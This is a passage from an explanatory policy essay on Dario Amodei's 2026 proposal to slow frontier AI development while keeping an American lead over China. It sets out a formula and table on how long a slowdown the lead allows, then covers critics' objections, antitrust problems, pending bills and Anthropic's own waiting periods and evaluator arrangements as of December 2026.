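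A lead can also shrink on its own while a slowdown is using it up. The British government's estimates for open-weight models imply that their lag fell by roughly one month every seven months between the start of 2025 and the middle of 2026. The longer a slowdown lasts, the more of the lead is lost this way, so a short stop would produce slightly more delay than a long period at half speed.

The rule could instead be too strict, because Chinese laboratories learn from American ones. *America First*, a newsletter post by mtslive, suggested that American laboratories could slow down together and keep their lead if Chinese releases depend heavily on what American models have already shown. The post called this speculation and proposed measuring how much of each foreign release derives from the public abilities of American models.

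All these possibilities fit into one formula. Let *L* be the estimated lead in months, *m* the amount by which the estimate is too high, *r* the number of months the lead would lose each month without any slowdown, and *T* how long the slowdown lasts. Let *k* be the share of any American delay that also delays China. China draws level when the American delay *D* satisfies

(1 − *k*) × *D* = *L* − *m* − *rT*.

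The table gives the delay this allows if American laboratories work at half speed, so that *T* is twice *D*.

| Assumption | Delay from a 6-month lead | Delay from an 18-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate is right and the lead is steady | 6 months | 18 months |
| The true lead is 3 months shorter than the estimate | 3 months | 15 months |
| The lead was already shrinking by a month every six months | 4.5 months | 13.5 months |
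| Both problems at once | 2.3 months | 11.3 months |
| The estimate is right, and China is delayed half as much as America | 12 months | 36 months |

Ordinary mistakes could use up most of the time a slowdown was supposed to provide if the lead were small, but the same mistakes would still leave almost a year of an 18-month lead. This is a better argument for a large lead than any in the May paper, because it shows what the extra months would be for.

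The last row shows a conflict between two of Anthropic's aims. If Chinese laboratories stopped copying American models through distillation, the lead would grow, but Chinese progress would also depend less on American progress. A 6-month lead lets America delay for a year if half of that delay carries over to China, and a 12-month lead allows the same delay if none of it carries over. If ending distillation moved America from the first situation to the second, China would be further behind, but America could not slow down for any longer.

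A slowdown that used up the whole lead would also leave the two countries level, and a neck-and-neck race was the outcome Anthropic most wanted to avoid in May. If the United States decided always to stay 6 months ahead, a 6-month lead would allow no slowdown and an 18-month lead would allow a year. Anyone who accepts the May paper's warning about near-parity should therefore conclude that America had little or no room to slow down in September.

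Amodei proposes widening the lead while slowing down. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) reports that he wants much the same chip controls as Anthropic requested in May, and better protection against model theft. He thinks these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also expects a wider lead to leave more room for negotiating limits with China later.

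The dangerous swarm that Amodei describes could exist within a year, but a lead large enough to allow a long slowdown might take until 2029 or later to build, so the lead may be too small when the extra time is most needed. The plan works better if the danger builds gradually, or if even a few months of careful work would prevent the worst accidents.

### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

Most of Amodei's competitors supported him in public. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the September essay within two days. Sam Altman said OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access, but Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta refused to join in and told the laboratories to police themselves.

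President Trump rejected the plan, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". Leavy agreed, calling the slowdown a gift to China. If the first country to build sufficiently powerful AI gains everything, the United States can't safely give up any of its lead. An American company that gives up six months might lose to a Chinese laboratory that makes an unexpected discovery in the fifth month.

The rule partly answers this charge, because it forbids any slowdown that would let China pass. But nobody knows exactly how long the lead is, so a slowdown could still let China pass by mistake. That risk is worth taking if the delay prevents more harm from accidents than it adds from a possible Chinese lead. Suppose a delay cuts the chance of losing control of AI by 3 percentage points and raises the chance of a Chinese lead by 1 point. The delay is then worthwhile unless a Chinese lead would be more than three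 times as bad as losing control.

Trump can reject this calculation only if he thinks the danger from AI itself is very small or the danger from China is much greater. He seems to hold the first view, since The New Indian Express reported that he called fear of AI a "hoax". Much of his disagreement with Amodei is therefore about how dangerous AI is, and better evidence about AI's danger would do more to settle the disagreement than another estimate of the lead.

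Amodei makes his opponents' argument easier by accepting their account of China. In the September essay, he agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Bessent had gone further, saying that nothing else would matter if China led. The New Indian Express applied the race model by Roussel and his colleagues to these statements. In that model, the more a state gains by winning, the fewer agreements are rational, so slowing down makes the least sense if victory is decisive, as some politicians say it is.

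The same article placed Amodei's plan in the model's most awkward case, where the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting once it sees a catastrophe as bad enough, and a shortage of chips doesn't make it stop. According to the article, Amodei gave three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing information about AI incidents with Beijing. Counting paragraphs is a crude way to judge a policy, but the point is good. Chip controls can slow China down, but evidence of danger might persuade it to slow down by choice, which would leave the American lead intact.

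### Is China an excuse to keep racing?

Many safety advocates think Amodei's condition about China lets Anthropic keep racing. The condition sets a maximum for the slowdown but no minimum, so a company that never slowed down would comply. A small lead is a reason not to risk any delay, and a politician can treat a large lead as something to protect, as Trump did when he postponed his testing order in May. A rule that required companies to use some of the lead to slow down would be harder to abuse.

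Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its models' abilities outran its safety measures, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Favaro and Clark argued in June that one company's pause does little except change which company is ahead. That is a reasonable defence of the decision, and research on races supports it to some extent, since in Gan's model one careful laboratory out of three achieves only about a quarter of the reduction in risk that a common rule would.

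But a commitment to pause also protects a company from its own later judgement. When a pause becomes necessary, it will probably be expensive, so executives will have reasons to decide that the danger isn't so bad. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei wrote that he believed AI could be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei hadn't explained why he believed this, or how the company would find out if it was wrong. Outsiders could more easily enforce a promise that came with a published test.

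The Center for AI Safety combined these complaints in a statement it organised on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signers said Anthropic was "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organisers also cited the dropped commitments. Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark signed, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

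The signers included both safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster. That breadth gives the charge of inconsistency some weight, but it also means they didn't agree on what Anthropic should do about it. An accelerationist could sign because they think Anthropic's warnings are insincere, while a safety researcher could sign because they think the warnings are right and Anthropic isn't acting on them.

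Amodei's main defence is what he calls the "Race to the Top", his belief that a successful company with good safety practices pushes others to copy them. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few people do this, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. OpenAI's decision to accept embedded evaluators is a good example of one company following another.

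He admits that the strategy has a drawback, because a company that leads has more influence over others but also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works, less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front. Mowshowitz used this concession to argue that if Anthropic could improve the industry from second place, it doesn't need to be first, and that by leading it encourages others to race on both safety and capabilities. OpenAI did both within days of the September essay. It copied Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and it unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

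Anthropic also points to sacrifices. Amodei has said that the company probably gave up a large part of a several-month lead by holding back the Mythos models, Freedom Bunker reported. Dianne Penn, head of product management for Anthropic's research, answered the complaint about new releases by saying, "We called for pacing, not pausing." That is accurate, since Amodei had written that pacing doesn't mean halting progress. But a commitment to pacing is hard to test, because nobody outside Anthropic can say how fast it would have gone otherwise.

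Amodei also gives two reasons besides China for refusing to pause. In the November essay, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", citing the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be built safely. Both reasons would still apply if China agreed to stop. Mowshowitz wants him to say plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he would not, a treaty with Beijing wouldn't change Anthropic's position.

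The June report suggests a partial answer, since Anthropic expected then to join a temporary pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably paused too. Amodei could support such a pause and oppose an indefinite one without contradicting himself. But that distinction is hard to find in the November essay alone, where he flatly rejects "stopping or pausing".

Mowshowitz also thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei thinks, especially because a Chinese laboratory that caught up might not be able to advance the frontier much further on its own. Matching a known result is easier than finding a new one. If he is right, losing the lead briefly would be less dangerous than the rule implies, and America could safely slow down for longer.

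### Who should set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who often analyzes essays by technology executives, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom. But he noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and he doubted that the industry should police itself. In a shorter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argued that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest can't be aligned. Karpf wrote that Amodei was very worried about AI, but not worried enough to delay the share sale.

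Karpf also attacked Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Banks obey the supervisors in their offices because the government can punish banks that don't. An evaluator invited by a company can publish a complaint if the agreement allows it, but can't fine anyone or stop a training run.

Amodei's November essay partly answers this objection. He asked Congress to let the government, or testers it licenses, block releases, and to put evaluators inside every frontier laboratory. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and insisted that complying with the new rules shouldn't protect a company from liability for harm. Amodei and Karpf are now fairly close on the need for enforceable law.

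Giving the power to government creates new worries. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic and the Commerce Department's June order, both in 2026, support this concern. Le Pogam also thought that regulating laboratories with large legal teams would let the biggest companies write the rules and keep others out. The New Indian Express traced that fear to the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit.

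Someone would also have to measure the lead, since under Amodei's rule how much the companies may slow down depends on it. A company that doesn't want to slow down has a reason to report a short lead and emphasise Chinese progress, while one that wants looser export controls has a reason to report a long lead. Government testers in the United States and Britain already compare Chinese and American models, so they would be a better choice than the companies. But they would need access to the companies' unreleased models, or they would underestimate America's lead.

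Congress could avoid some of these problems by requiring a fixed delay instead of one that depends on the lead. Under Amodei's proposal, for example, a company that trains a model that advances the frontier would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would stop each generation of AI from immediately speeding up the next.

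If each wait delayed progress by its full length, a 6-month lead would last only two or three generations of models, and an 18-month lead six to nine. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited. But if new generations began to arrive every few months, a fixed wait for each one could still use up a short lead within a year or so.

### What had changed by December 2026

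Anthropic has adopted weaker versions of several of its proposals. The table compares them with what Amodei wants Congress to require, as described by Freedom Bunker, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) and La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

| Principle | What Anthropic does now | What the law would require |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Its own responsible scaling officer approves assessments before more powerful training runs | Assessments before companies train or internally deploy advanced models |
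| Testing | It holds back new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse | Independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models |
| Evaluators | Outside evaluators work inside the company | The same at every frontier laboratory |
| Limit on self-improvement | A 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help build its successor, except for safety work | A wait of 60 to 90 days |
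| Pacing | It has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks | Regulators could block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards |

Anthropic's own waiting period is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one it wants for everybody. That fits its argument that a company puts itself at a heavy disadvantage by slowing down alone. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

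The delay is small compared with the recent acceleration. METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, a year at the new pace would produce about 77 per cent more progress than a year at the old pace. Amodei had warned in September that progress would still seem fast.

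Sceptics also question whether the delay was a sacrifice. Anthropic disclosed it in its share prospectus in late October, describing it as a way to better protect the new model's weights from theft. A month later Amodei presented it as part of pacing the frontier, gave both security and alignment as reasons, and said no incident had caused it. Both accounts can be true, since better security takes time and a stolen model would shorten the American lead. But if Anthropic would have waited anyway, it didn't give up much by delaying.

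Holding back releases does even less to slow AI development, because Anthropic can still use an unreleased model for its own research. It keeps dangerous abilities away from criminals, but the 14-day wait matters more for recursive self-improvement. The company has also moved dozens of technical staff from improving models' abilities to alignment and security, and plans to move more than 100 others. It says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems.

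The evaluators are working, but with less access than Amodei promised. Mowshowitz judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was giving them as much access as an employee has, because both companies have trade secrets to protect. The voluntary White House accord in September encouraged similar arrangements across the industry.

The second step of the plan has hardly begun, partly because of competition law. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss limits on progress. On 18 September, six days after his essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic,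 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

A law that slowed every company would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same rule don't need to agree with each other to slow down. Companies can also adopt some safety measures on their own, and Altman said safety work needn't wait for a waiver. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

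By 4 December, members of Congress had made three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence altogether. None of these measures had become law by then.

Amodei was still calling for both a lead and a slowdown. According to Mowshowitz, he backed three bills on export controls and chip security alongside his proposals for American companies. Calling for both corrects the main omission in the May paper.

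Amodei's competitors showed little sign of slowing down. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since the middle of October, and in September one of its executives had reported seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic itself released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It plans to start training its next model in January, and Amodei says he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the progress on security and alignment by then.
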